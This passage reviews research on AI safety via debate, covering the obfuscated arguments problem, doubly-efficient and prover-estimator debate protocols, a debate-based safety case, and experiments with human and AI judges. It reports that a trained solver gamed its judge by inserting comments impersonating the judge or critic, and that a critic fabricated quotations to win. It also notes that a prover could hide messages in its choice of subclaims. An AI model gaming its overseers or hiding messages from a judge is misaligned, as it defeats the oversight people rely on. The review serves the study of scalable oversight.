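In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* named the second effect the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument has many steps, at least one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) retells an example from that work, in which a dishonest debater claims that a number like x is prime.

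The argument is harmless when the number is small. Take 8,051, which is 83·97. The dishonest first debater claims that no number from 2 to 45 divides it and no number from 46 to 89 divides it, so it is prime. (She can stop at 89 because any number that is not prime has a factor between 2 and its square root.) The second debater tries the divisions, finds that 83 works, and disputes the second claim. The first debater splits that range in two, the second debater picks the half containing 83, and they repeat this until the judge only has to divide 8,051 by 83.

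For x, the range contains about 10³⁰⁰ numbers. The first debater can halve it just as easily, and after about 1,000 explanations a single number remains. The second debater can be sure that x is not prime, because efficient tests detect this without finding a factor. For example, if 15 were prime, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without revealing 3 or 5. But such a test gives her no hint about where the factor lies, so she doesn't know which half to choose. If she guesses at every step, her chance of reaching the factor is about one in 10³⁰⁰. If she misses it, the debate ends at a true statement, the judge verifies it, and the liar wins. The liar doesn't need to know where the false step is either.

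A lying first debater always loses in Ideal Debate because every explanation of a false statement contains a false statement, and the second debater can find it. When the debaters have limited power, the explanation still contains a false statement, but the second debater may not find it. D_h doesn't change, because its definition doesn't mention debaters, so "x is prime" is still outside it. But the first debater can now win with a statement outside D_h, so the equivalence no longer holds.

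The second debater could tell the judge that the argument contains an error she cannot locate. But if the judge accepts this complaint, a dishonest second debater can use it against any long argument. Suppose y is a 600-digit prime, and an honest first debater argues that it is prime using the same kind of ranges. Her transcript looks just like the liar's, so a judge who treats the two arguments alike must either reject a sound one or accept a false one. The judge could instead ask for the results of a primality test on x and y, but many long arguments have no such independent check.

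Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem also arose on its own outside number theory, in Barnes's experiments with people. They took this as a sign that trained debaters may drift towards obfuscated arguments in some settings.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed protocols in which the first debater can't divide the problem however she likes. Both debaters start with the same written procedure, M, which answers the question in T steps. Some steps are ordinary calculations, and others require a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. The debaters must predict these judgements, while the judge can obtain real ones.

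In the simplest protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, using the few earlier results it depends on. If Alice has lied about the final answer, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by following M himself and comparing results.

This prevents the obfuscated argument about x. If M tries every possible factor, it has far too many steps for either debater to follow. If M is an efficient primality test, any false step is easy to find, and Alice cannot replace the test with a list of ranges that nobody can search.

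Alice's full record may be too long for a judge to search, so this protocol relies on cross-examining copies of the debaters. In a version without copies, the debaters repeatedly halve the computation instead, and the judge must read a description of the whole memory, S, at each midpoint. The table gives the resources required, up to constant factors, where l is the length of one question put to human judgement.

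| Procedure with T steps | Work for each honest debater | Time for the judge | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory S, no copies | T log T | S log T | constant |
| With cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant |
| With cross-examination and judgements that vary | K²·T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

"Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater does little more work than M itself requires, and the judge does much less. The honest debater wins even if her opponent has unlimited computing power.

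The last row covers judgements that people disagree about. In one example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the procedure excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice says a person would find such a flaw in a particular study with probability ¾. If Bob disputes this, the organisers ask human raters. Alice wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw.

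If Bob accepts the figure, the debaters must settle on one result before continuing. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The study counts as flawed if the final number is at most 0.75. As long as one debater picks at random, the other cannot influence the outcome. Irving and colleagues had left open how to debate random processes, since a liar can present an unusual run as typical, but this procedure prevents the liar from choosing the run.

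K measures how strongly small errors in these probabilities affect the answer. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 separate judgements all to be "yes". The conclusion is certain if every judgement is certain, but if each has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An error of 0.01 in each judgement has become an error of 0.63 in the conclusion, so K must be at least 63. If the procedure instead picks one of the 100 judgements at random and follows it, the error stays at 0.01 and K can be about 1. The theorem requires a known limit on K, and the judge saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

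Under these conditions, the judge accepts a correct "yes" with probability at least 3/5 and an incorrect one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. The number of human judgements is constant in the sense that it doesn't grow with T, but that doesn't mean that a few raters would be enough. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge needs 192·150²·ln 100, or about 20 million, samples to settle one disputed step. A tighter proof could probably lower this figure.

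Someone also has to supply M. If the researcher has no plan for the caffeine question, Alice can propose one and justify it step by step. M then consists of checking her justification and carrying out the plan. This extends the result to every question whose answer has a written justification that people could check given enough time.

In Harth's terms, doubly-efficient debate recovers the answers in D_h whose whole debate tree is small enough to write out and whose explanations Alice can find. It loses the advantage of the original game, whose short debates made much larger trees usable.

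The tree can be too large even for an answer that an AI system reaches quickly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in a form another AI system can check but far too long to produce in a form a person can check. If the length for a person grew as the cube of the length for an AI system, 10,000 steps could become a trillion. Barnes gave another kind of example on AXRP. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout its training data and seems reasonable. Checking this claim would require going through all the data again, which couldn't be done every time the rule came up in a debate.

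### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol brings back short debates but gives the second debater, Bob, a different task. In the original recursive game, Bob has to point to a false statement. In the 2025 protocol, Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each statement is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to show that his probabilities are wrong. If neither can find the flaw in Alice's argument, Bob wins.

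A debate with d layers of explanations works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw turns his probability into "yes" or "no", and Alice receives a starting payment if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
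3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw selects one combination, and a fixed rule determines whether the main claim would hold in that case. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with Bob's probability for that subclaim. At the bottom, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

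A payment equals 1 for "true" or 0 for "false", minus Bob's earlier probability, with the sign reversed if Alice said "too high". Payments grow by a fixed factor, ρ, each round, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains. An honest Alice may therefore lose small amounts early, but she gains more when Bob has to contradict himself or face the human judgement.

#### A debate about three trials

Suppose the claim is that at least two of three trials found that a drug works, and in fact all three did. Alice gives one layer of explanations, with a subclaim about each trial. For this claim ρ is 1.5, for reasons explained below, so the starting payment is (1/1.5)², or 0.444. Payments in the middle round have a weight of 1/1.5, or 0.667, and payments in the last round have a weight of 1.

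If Bob is truthful, he gives a probability of 1 for the claim and for each trial, and Alice gets only the starting payment. If he instead gives the claim a probability of 0.4, the draw matches Alice's answer 40% of the time, so her average starting payment falls to 0.178. She says his probability is too low, and he has to give probabilities for the three trials.

Bob can stay consistent by saying there is a 0.6 probability that two of the three trials failed, with each pair equally likely. Each trial then has a 0.6 probability of having succeeded. Alice picks any one and again says "too low". The judge reads the trial and confirms that it succeeded, which earns Alice 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Bob can instead switch to the truth and say that all three trials succeeded. That contradicts his figure of 0.4 for the claim, and Alice earns 0.667·(1 − 0.4) = 0.4 one round earlier.

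| Bob's strategy | Start | Middle round | Last round | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful throughout | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 0.4 for the claim, 0.6 for each trial | 0.178 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.578 |
| 0.4 for the claim, then truthful | 0.178 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.578 |

Bob does worse by lying in both cases. He saved 0.267 at the start but lost 0.4 later.

#### Stability

The payments deterred Bob from lying because he needed large errors about individual trials to produce a large error about the claim. Suppose the claim is instead that all three trials succeeded. To defend his figure of 0.4, Bob now says there is a 0.6 probability that exactly one trial failed, and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each trial then has a 0.8 probability of success, so Alice earns only 0.2 in the last round. With the same payments as before, her total would be 0.378, less than the 0.444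 she gets from a truthful Bob, so Bob would do better by lying.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a way of splitting a claim into subclaims ρ-stable if the claim has a probability of at most ρ·ε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. If the claim requires at least two of three trials to hold up, it is wrong only when at least two fail together. An error probability of 0.4 for each trial can then produce one of at most 0.6 for the claim, so ρ is 1.5. If the claim requires all three, one failure is enough to make it wrong, and ρ is 3.

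The protocol still works with ρ = 3, but the payments have to rise more steeply, and Alice's guaranteed payment falls from 0.444 to 0.111. With ten layers, her guaranteed payment would be about 0.012 for ρ = 1.5 and about 0.000006 for ρ = 3. A signal this weak would be very hard to train on in practice.

In the 2025 paper's example, the claim is that a majority of published studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. With twelve studies, eight are favourable, and a critic has to overturn two to remove the majority. If he picks two of the eight at random, each has a ¼ chance of being overturned, but the claim always fails, so ρ is 4. If all twelve were favourable, he would have to overturn six, and ρ would be 2. Additional evidence therefore makes an argument more stable. For a large change to a program, Alice should supply enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts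 each of them.

Harth's explanations are as unstable as possible in this respect. All n + 1 statements in an explanation must be true, so ρ is n + 1, which lets Bob spread his doubt across them in small amounts. To use prover-estimator debate well, Alice needs to build redundancy into her explanations, for example by claiming that at least eight of twelve pieces of evidence hold up.

The first version of the proof had an error because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are coauthors of the July 2026 version, found and repaired the error. The corrected definition requires stability to hold however the errors in the subclaims depend on one another, so Alice doesn't have to know those dependencies.

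#### An obfuscated argument under the new rules

In the earlier example, x is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test and gives her main claim a probability of 0, so she receives no starting payment. He doesn't know where the factor is, so he says that exactly one range contains it and that all four are equally likely. Each of Alice's subclaims then has a probability of 0.75.

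This is consistent with his first answer, and Alice has to show that one of the four figures is wrong. If she picks a range and says that 0.75 is too low, she is right in three cases out of four. If the truth were revealed at this point, she would gain 0.25 in those cases and lose 0.75 in the fourth, for an average gain of zero. Splitting the range again doesn't help her. Bob gives a probability of 0.75 that all four new ranges are free of factors and 0.25 that one of them contains the factor, so each subclaim has a probability of 0.9375. Alice can gain only if she knows more about the factor's position than Bob's probabilities reflect. The theorem allows Bob to consult copies of Alice, so he can use what she knows.

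The protocol does not distinguish this argument from the honest one about the prime y. If an honest Alice defends y with four ranges in each round, her ρ is 4, and her guaranteed payment after 500 rounds is almost zero. She needs a more stable argument or a different method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

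#### The theorem and its price

The main theorem has one part for honest provers and one for dishonest ones. First, suppose that for all but a small fraction γ of questions, some available strategy for Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly, and that the argument is ρ-stable except for another fraction γ. Then she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average on all but a fraction 2γ of questions, whatever Bob does. Second, for every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that keeps her average payment to at most

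P(Alice is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as one likes, at a cost. A prover who is right half the time can therefore expect only about half as much as one who is always right. The second part doesn't require stability. If a claim has only unstable arguments, Alice cannot be sure of winning with it even if it is true, but she gains nothing by lying.

Bob's work grows in proportion to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims and n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) comes from having to give a probability for every combination of subclaims. It is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to keep her lists short. η must also be smaller than the reward for honesty, which shrinks with every layer. When η shrinks at the same rate, Bob's work grows roughly as ρ^(2d), while the full tree has q^d endings. The protocol then saves work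 in deep debates only if ρ² is less than q. Five pieces of evidence that all agree meet this condition if a majority is enough (ρ is 5/3), but the three trials only just meet it.

To prove that a good Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one who considers every combination equally likely. Whenever some test built from Alice's strategy can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities to defeat that test. After a limited number of corrections, no such test remains. Nobody can carry out this construction, because each correction requires knowing the truth. The proof shows that a good Bob of moderate size exists, but not whether training would find him.

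The paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. It also shows that, if the theorem's conditions nearly always hold, Alice answers correctly with high probability once she has found her best strategy against such an opponent.

Prover-estimator debate recovers the answers in D_h that have at least one stable argument in which the prover can answer every part. Unlike in doubly-efficient debate, the argument's tree can be too large to write out. Neither protocol recovers the answer "the smaller prime factor of x ends in 7", because no realistic prover can find out whether it is true.

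### How much the judge has to read

In Harth's game, the judge verifies one statement, but she may have to read much of the transcript to understand it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of a debate that the judge has to inspect to decide correctly.

Their protocol resembles the one in which Alice writes down every step. A circuit is a computation made of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice, who argues that the output is 0, writes down the output of every gate. Bob either points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs or shows that the final output is 1. The judge reads which gate Bob chose and then looks up three bits: the gate's output and its two inputs.

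The circuit "(a and b) or c" outputs 1 when a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. If Alice admits that "a and b" gives 1 but claims that the final output is 0, she is wrong about the second gate. If she claims that "a and b" gives 0, she is wrong about the first. In either case, Bob can name the gate she got wrong, and the judge can check it without working through the whole circuit.

Naming one gate among m takes about log₂ m bits, so the judge inspects log₂ m + 3 bits, or 13 for a circuit of 1,024 gates. The same method works when the circuit represents a judge's whole procedure for deciding some other debate. Alice and Bob hold that debate, Alice writes down how the judge would evaluate it, and Bob points to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this to show that a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class from the 2018 theorem, by inspecting a number of bits proportional to log n, where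 n is the length of the input. If the judge also receives some fixed advice for each input length, the result extends to a larger class, PSPACE/poly, and no problem outside that class can be decided by inspecting so few bits.

She cannot do much better. With one query, she can look at only one place. Where she looks next can depend on the first answer, so with two queries she might look at any of three places, and with ℓ queries at any of fewer than 2^ℓ. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, she must be able to query any of them, so a 1,000-bit input requires at least ten queries. Letting her choose at random saves at most about three queries.

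Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries at around 20 for a million-bit input, which is roughly the minimum. If the judge's procedure needs a trillion gates, their formula gives about 43, still very few. Each gate's inputs are also specified, so the judge always knows where to find the context she needs. Ordinary arguments seldom make this clear, which is why the reader could not judge "y = a·b".

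The debaters in these proofs again have unlimited power. The result covers the same answers as the 2018 theorem and reduces the judge's share of the work, but it does not help against obfuscated arguments. The paper lists limited debaters and judgements about human values as open problems.

### Doing without the second debater

Obfuscated arguments defeat the second debater, so one response is to use only one debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) objected that debate requires two equally able systems, one of which tells the truth, and asked when a single untrusted system could convince a judge.

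Computer scientists had long known that a judge can reliably check any computation in PSPACE by questioning a single powerful prover. But those methods require a full mathematical description of the computation. Nobody has one for human judgement, so it has to be treated as a black box. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no method of this kind works for every computation that consults a black box.

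Suppose a conclusion depends on a million human judgements, and the prover reports them all. If every judgement must be "yes", a single lie can make a false conclusion look true, and a judge who checks 50 judgements at random has a 0.005% chance of finding it. If the conclusion requires only a majority, and 40% of the true answers are "yes", the prover has to falsify at least a tenth of the million judgements. A judge who checks 50 at random then has a 0.9⁵⁰ chance, or about 0.5%, of missing every lie.

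Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if changing a fraction ε of the black box's answers never changes the result. For such computations, they built protocols in which the number of human judgements grows with 1/ε instead of with the number in the full computation. Random checks alone are not enough, because later questions may depend on earlier answers, and a prover could adjust her record after learning which parts of it the judge wants to see. She therefore first sends checksums, short summaries that tie her to one record. The judge then questions her to check whether the record fits both the checksums and the computation.

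Two of the protocols for robust computations prevent even a prover with unlimited computing power from cheating. A third needs fewer exchanges but protects only against provers with limited computing power. A fourth, for black boxes with a simple algebraic structure, also protects only against limited provers, but the judge has to consult the black box only once. Chen and colleagues suggest that one could give a database this structure, but human judgement is not known to have it.

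The protocols recover answers whose supporting computation can tolerate some wrong judgements and is short enough for the prover to carry out. The debate results of 2023 and 2025 work best for much the same answers. Stability, robustness and the limit on K all exclude arguments in which one small mistake about the evidence overturns the conclusion. Chen and colleagues think organisers can often add robustness by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority view, though this doesn't help against mistakes that people share.

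### Debate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* in 2025. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the sketch combines theoretical and empirical evidence, and that their own protocol contributes to the theoretical side.

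Such an argument has to deal with the possibility that debate cannot answer some of the questions a developer cares about. Prover-estimator debate lets developers partly test whether it can, so they would not have to prove beforehand that every question is answerable. If the questions have stable arguments that the prover can supply, and training succeeds, the prover's average reward should reach a level that developers can calculate in advance. If no such arguments exist, the reward should stay below that level, and developers would know that they cannot rely on the prover's answers.

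The payment could be low because the questions lack stable arguments, because the prover doesn't know the answers, or because training has not gone on long enough, and the payment alone doesn't distinguish these causes. A high payment is reassuring only if Bob is nearly as good as the theorem requires. A poorly trained Bob would let Alice earn just as much with false answers, which is the danger Harth saw in a weak second debater. The developers therefore need separate evidence of Bob's ability.

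Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the safety case still has many holes. These include systematic errors in human judgements, which Irving's modified debate addresses, and the possibility that a prover hides information in her choice of subclaims. Many sets of subclaims may support the same true answer, so a prover could use her choice among them to pass on a message the judge doesn't notice.

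## Experiments with real judges, 2020 to 2026

Theorems about debate take the judge's abilities as given, so it takes experiments to find out what real judges can verify. A direct test of Harth's hypothesis would need a judge whose unaided answers to the question are no better than guesses. The first debater would explain an answer layer by layer, and a capable opponent would choose which statement to have explained next. The judge would see only the final statement and the context needed to understand it, and would accept or reject that statement. The organisers would have to know the right answers so that they could assign true answers to some first debaters and false ones to others.

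A weak opponent would make the test too easy, because they would often miss the statement the judge cannot verify. If the tree is small, the organisers can do without an opponent by having judges rate every final statement and counting only the lowest rating.

They would also have to find out why a debate went wrong. A true answer may lose because no explanation of it ends in statements that this judge can verify, because the first debater missed a good explanation, or because the judge rejected something she was able to verify. If a false answer wins, either the opponent missed the false statement or the judge accepted it. Repeating the questions with better debaters would show how often the debaters were responsible.

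### Judging one step at a time

Ought (2020) came close to such a test in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, almost a year before Harth stated the hypothesis. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film is progressive about gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and supported it with subclaims, each backed by quotes from the review. Another expert added quotes meant to undermine the steps.

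Participants saw neither the review nor the rest of the argument. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and rated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were, in effect judging an implication statement. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotes and rated how likely the subclaim was to be true. At least four people rated each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. One weak step therefore led to rejection, just as it would have if a perfect second debater had steered the debate to it.

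Ought built 51 arguments and collected 2,722 ratings, enough to cover every step of 49 of them. People who saw only the main claim did no better than guessing, with a median rating of 50% for both true and false claims. The table compares this baseline with arguments that support the claim directly with quotes and arguments that add a layer of subclaims between the claim and the quotes.

| What the judges rated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
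|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim with subclaims, subclaims with quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the ratings, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. This may make the last row, where ten of the eleven accepted claims were true, look more successful than it should. In that row, a step passed if nearly all its ratings were above 23%. When Ought instead required a median rating above 75%, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. The results also didn't show that two layers work better than one, although a second layer is meant to make more answers verifiable.

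To study the mistakes, Ought used a setting in which a step passed, roughly, if three quarters of its ratings were above 50%. Nine false claims passed. In eight of the nine arguments, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing, and eight contained steps that were still complicated. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. He was actually pleased by its artistic treatment of history. Judges deciding whether the subclaims implied the claim did not notice the leap, and the rebutting expert could not explain it because the rules allowed only quotes.

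This is the kind of judge error a lying first debater would look for. The second debater in Harth's game could not have helped either, because she would have pointed to the same step and the judge would have accepted it.

Another false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the quotes, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". These phrases could describe teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. A judge who accepts only what she is very confident of should reject this step, because the quotes don't establish the activists' age. But with a stricter standard she would also reject more true claims, and half of the 24 true claims had already failed.

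Ought traced eight of those twelve failures at least partly to mistakes by the experts who had built the arguments, which makes them failures of a weak first debater. In six of the twelve, including some of those eight, the evidence was indirect. For example, one review describes a decent woman who suffers a series of small humiliations until she snaps. The paragraph is favourable to the film, but no single sentence in it gives much evidence of the film's quality. These six cases are the best candidates for answers that do not decompose, at least not into two layers with quotes of 200 characters. Ought expected larger trees to help but had not tried them.

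The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment, and Ought had told them to choose claims that suited a two-layer argument. That should have made the task easier than it would be for arbitrary questions about a text. They also wrote short arguments by hand, so they were far from the ideal first debater.

### Debates over a hidden text

Later experimenters stopped using the tree and let debaters argue freely. Many of them used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people read a text and write an argument, with evidence, for one of two answers. Judges with little time saw the opposing arguments side by side. Neither one nor two turns of debate significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

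A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the text, so the judge could see only the quotes the debaters chose. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is right half the time. Debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Since people succeeded on questions from the same set, Parrish's short debates and GPT-4's debates probably failed more because of the debaters and the format than because of the answers.

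In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues optimised language models to debate persuasively, which made the judges more accurate. As Recchia and colleagues note, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate. But Michael thought the AI judge in this comparison was far too easy to exploit, because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) therefore used a calibrated judge, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. Training models to win debates raised this judge's accuracy by about four percentage points, while training them as consultants brought no comparable gain.

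These debates test whether an opponent can find the right quote and make the judge see its importance. The judge's only handicap is that she has not read the text. If the question is why a captain burned a letter and the story contains his reason, an honest debater can quote it and give the judge the information she lacked. Nobody has to repeatedly break claims into simpler ones. The judge also reads the whole exchange and decides which side is more convincing overall, so a persuasive debater can win without having verified anything.

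*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a format of this kind, with no tree and no single point the judge must focus on. According to the update, the process should be less brittle, but some questions become extremely resource-intensive or even impossible to resolve.

The gains from debate shrink when the judge can read the text too, whereas gains from better reasoning should survive. This suggested to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, that part of the benefit was finding evidence. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had weak models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic tasks, which had no hidden texts. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge for the answer directly. That result alone does not show whether the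 arguments were too hard to break down or the debaters had nothing useful to add.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied why some debates help and others don't. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, played by the same model, agreed or disagreed, giving reasons. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the judge was given the proposer's argument but not the critic's.

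They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
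|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points, still clearly above zero.

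In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as something to check. For instance, the critic might give an input on which the program fails, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism. Both of these pairs worked on the same programming problems as the large Qwen models, so they probably failed because the critics were weak and the judges careless, rather than because the problems were hard to explain.

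The gains came mainly from rejecting wrong answers, which judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate. They rejected right answers about as often as they did without it. This is evidence about refuting wrong answers more than about Harth's hypothesis, which is about defending correct ones. A debater can refute a program with one failing input, but defending a correct program requires an argument that it works on every input.

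Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who also read the rebuttals reached the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. The experiment therefore tested the effect of one well-chosen objection. The judge also saw the whole problem and the whole exchange. The puzzles do meet one condition of a direct test well, because the judges could solve few of them alone.

Judge quality matters in other setups too. In the debates in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the overseer did better as its general ability increased, but greater ability gave its adversary no further advantage.

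### Training against a judge who makes mistakes

Models in training have many chances to discover what a judge gets wrong. Kenton and colleagues studied this in 2026 with competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, a solver called Alice received a reward when the judge thought her answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic called Bob could write a short objection before the judge decided, and he received whatever share of the reward Alice lost.

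In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's own written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob present, the judge's verdicts kept about their initial reliability for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without Bob, 74.7% against 72.6%. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed a bit less than half the gap. The stability is the more useful result, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training the baseline.

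Debate brought a similar danger, this time from Bob's critiques. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit their length, to 150 words in the loosest setting, and thought that Bob would otherwise exploit the judge by default. When they weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and restricting its replies to fewer than fifty words, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. A rebuttal from Alice helped with the weakened judge but made no difference with the standard one. In concurrent work, Wells and colleagues also found that critics won with spurious objections.

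These are judge errors, and a separate test supports this reading. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, he learned to do it accurately. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. He could evidently learn to recognise the truth, but he had more difficulty finding explanations that would convince this judge. It is unclear whether a better debater could have found them. The least likely cause of his slow improvement is that no suitable explanations existed, because competition problems normally have solutions in steps that a trained person can check.

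The experiment does not test the hypothesis directly. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. It also had to decide whether the final answer was right rather than whether one step was valid. A flawed argument can still end in the right number, so a judge that found a flaw still had to solve the problem to check the answer. In another trial without a critic, Alice wrote her solution as short numbered steps. This format did worse than the ordinary baseline, which suggests that dividing an argument into steps does not protect the judge if nobody points out the bad step.

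### People as judges again

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) again used human judges. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

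Debate significantly raised accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. When the final question was about a related point that the debaters had not discussed, accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance.

The judges had only two options to choose from, and they were still wrong more than two times in five after a debate. In a larger pool that included groups who later discussed their verdicts, 61.3% of judgements were right after the debate. The figure was 75% among people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Harth's judge is supposed to accept only what she is very confident of, but the very confident people here were wrong a quarter of the time.

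Combining judges' answers helped only a little. In groups drawn from the same data, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%, compared with 61.3% for individual judges. The small gain suggests that many judges made the same mistakes. Discussing the case after the debate made almost no difference.

These participants were a good choice for testing debate because they knew too little to answer alone. But the debates were a poor test of recursive explanation, because the format did not require either debater to lead the judge to a fact she could check for herself. If one debater says that a market for supersonic flights existed in the 1970s and the other says that there was only research, the judge needs a document or similar evidence to decide between them. The results therefore do not show whether the remaining errors were mistakes in judging or arose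 because the debates never reached a statement the judge could verify.

Judge error is clearer among the AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 85.3% of the time before the debate and 78.9% after it, so it gave up some answers it already had right, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Because these models knew most of the answers in advance, the figures show how well they withstand bad arguments but give little evidence of how far debate can help them answer questions they couldn't answer alone.

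### Recursive debates and claim-by-claim checks

Experiments that follow the recursive format are rare. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) implemented prover-estimator debate, in which an estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the last claim of each debate in place of a human judge. As a baseline, Guan and Hou used a game very close to Harth's, in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack.

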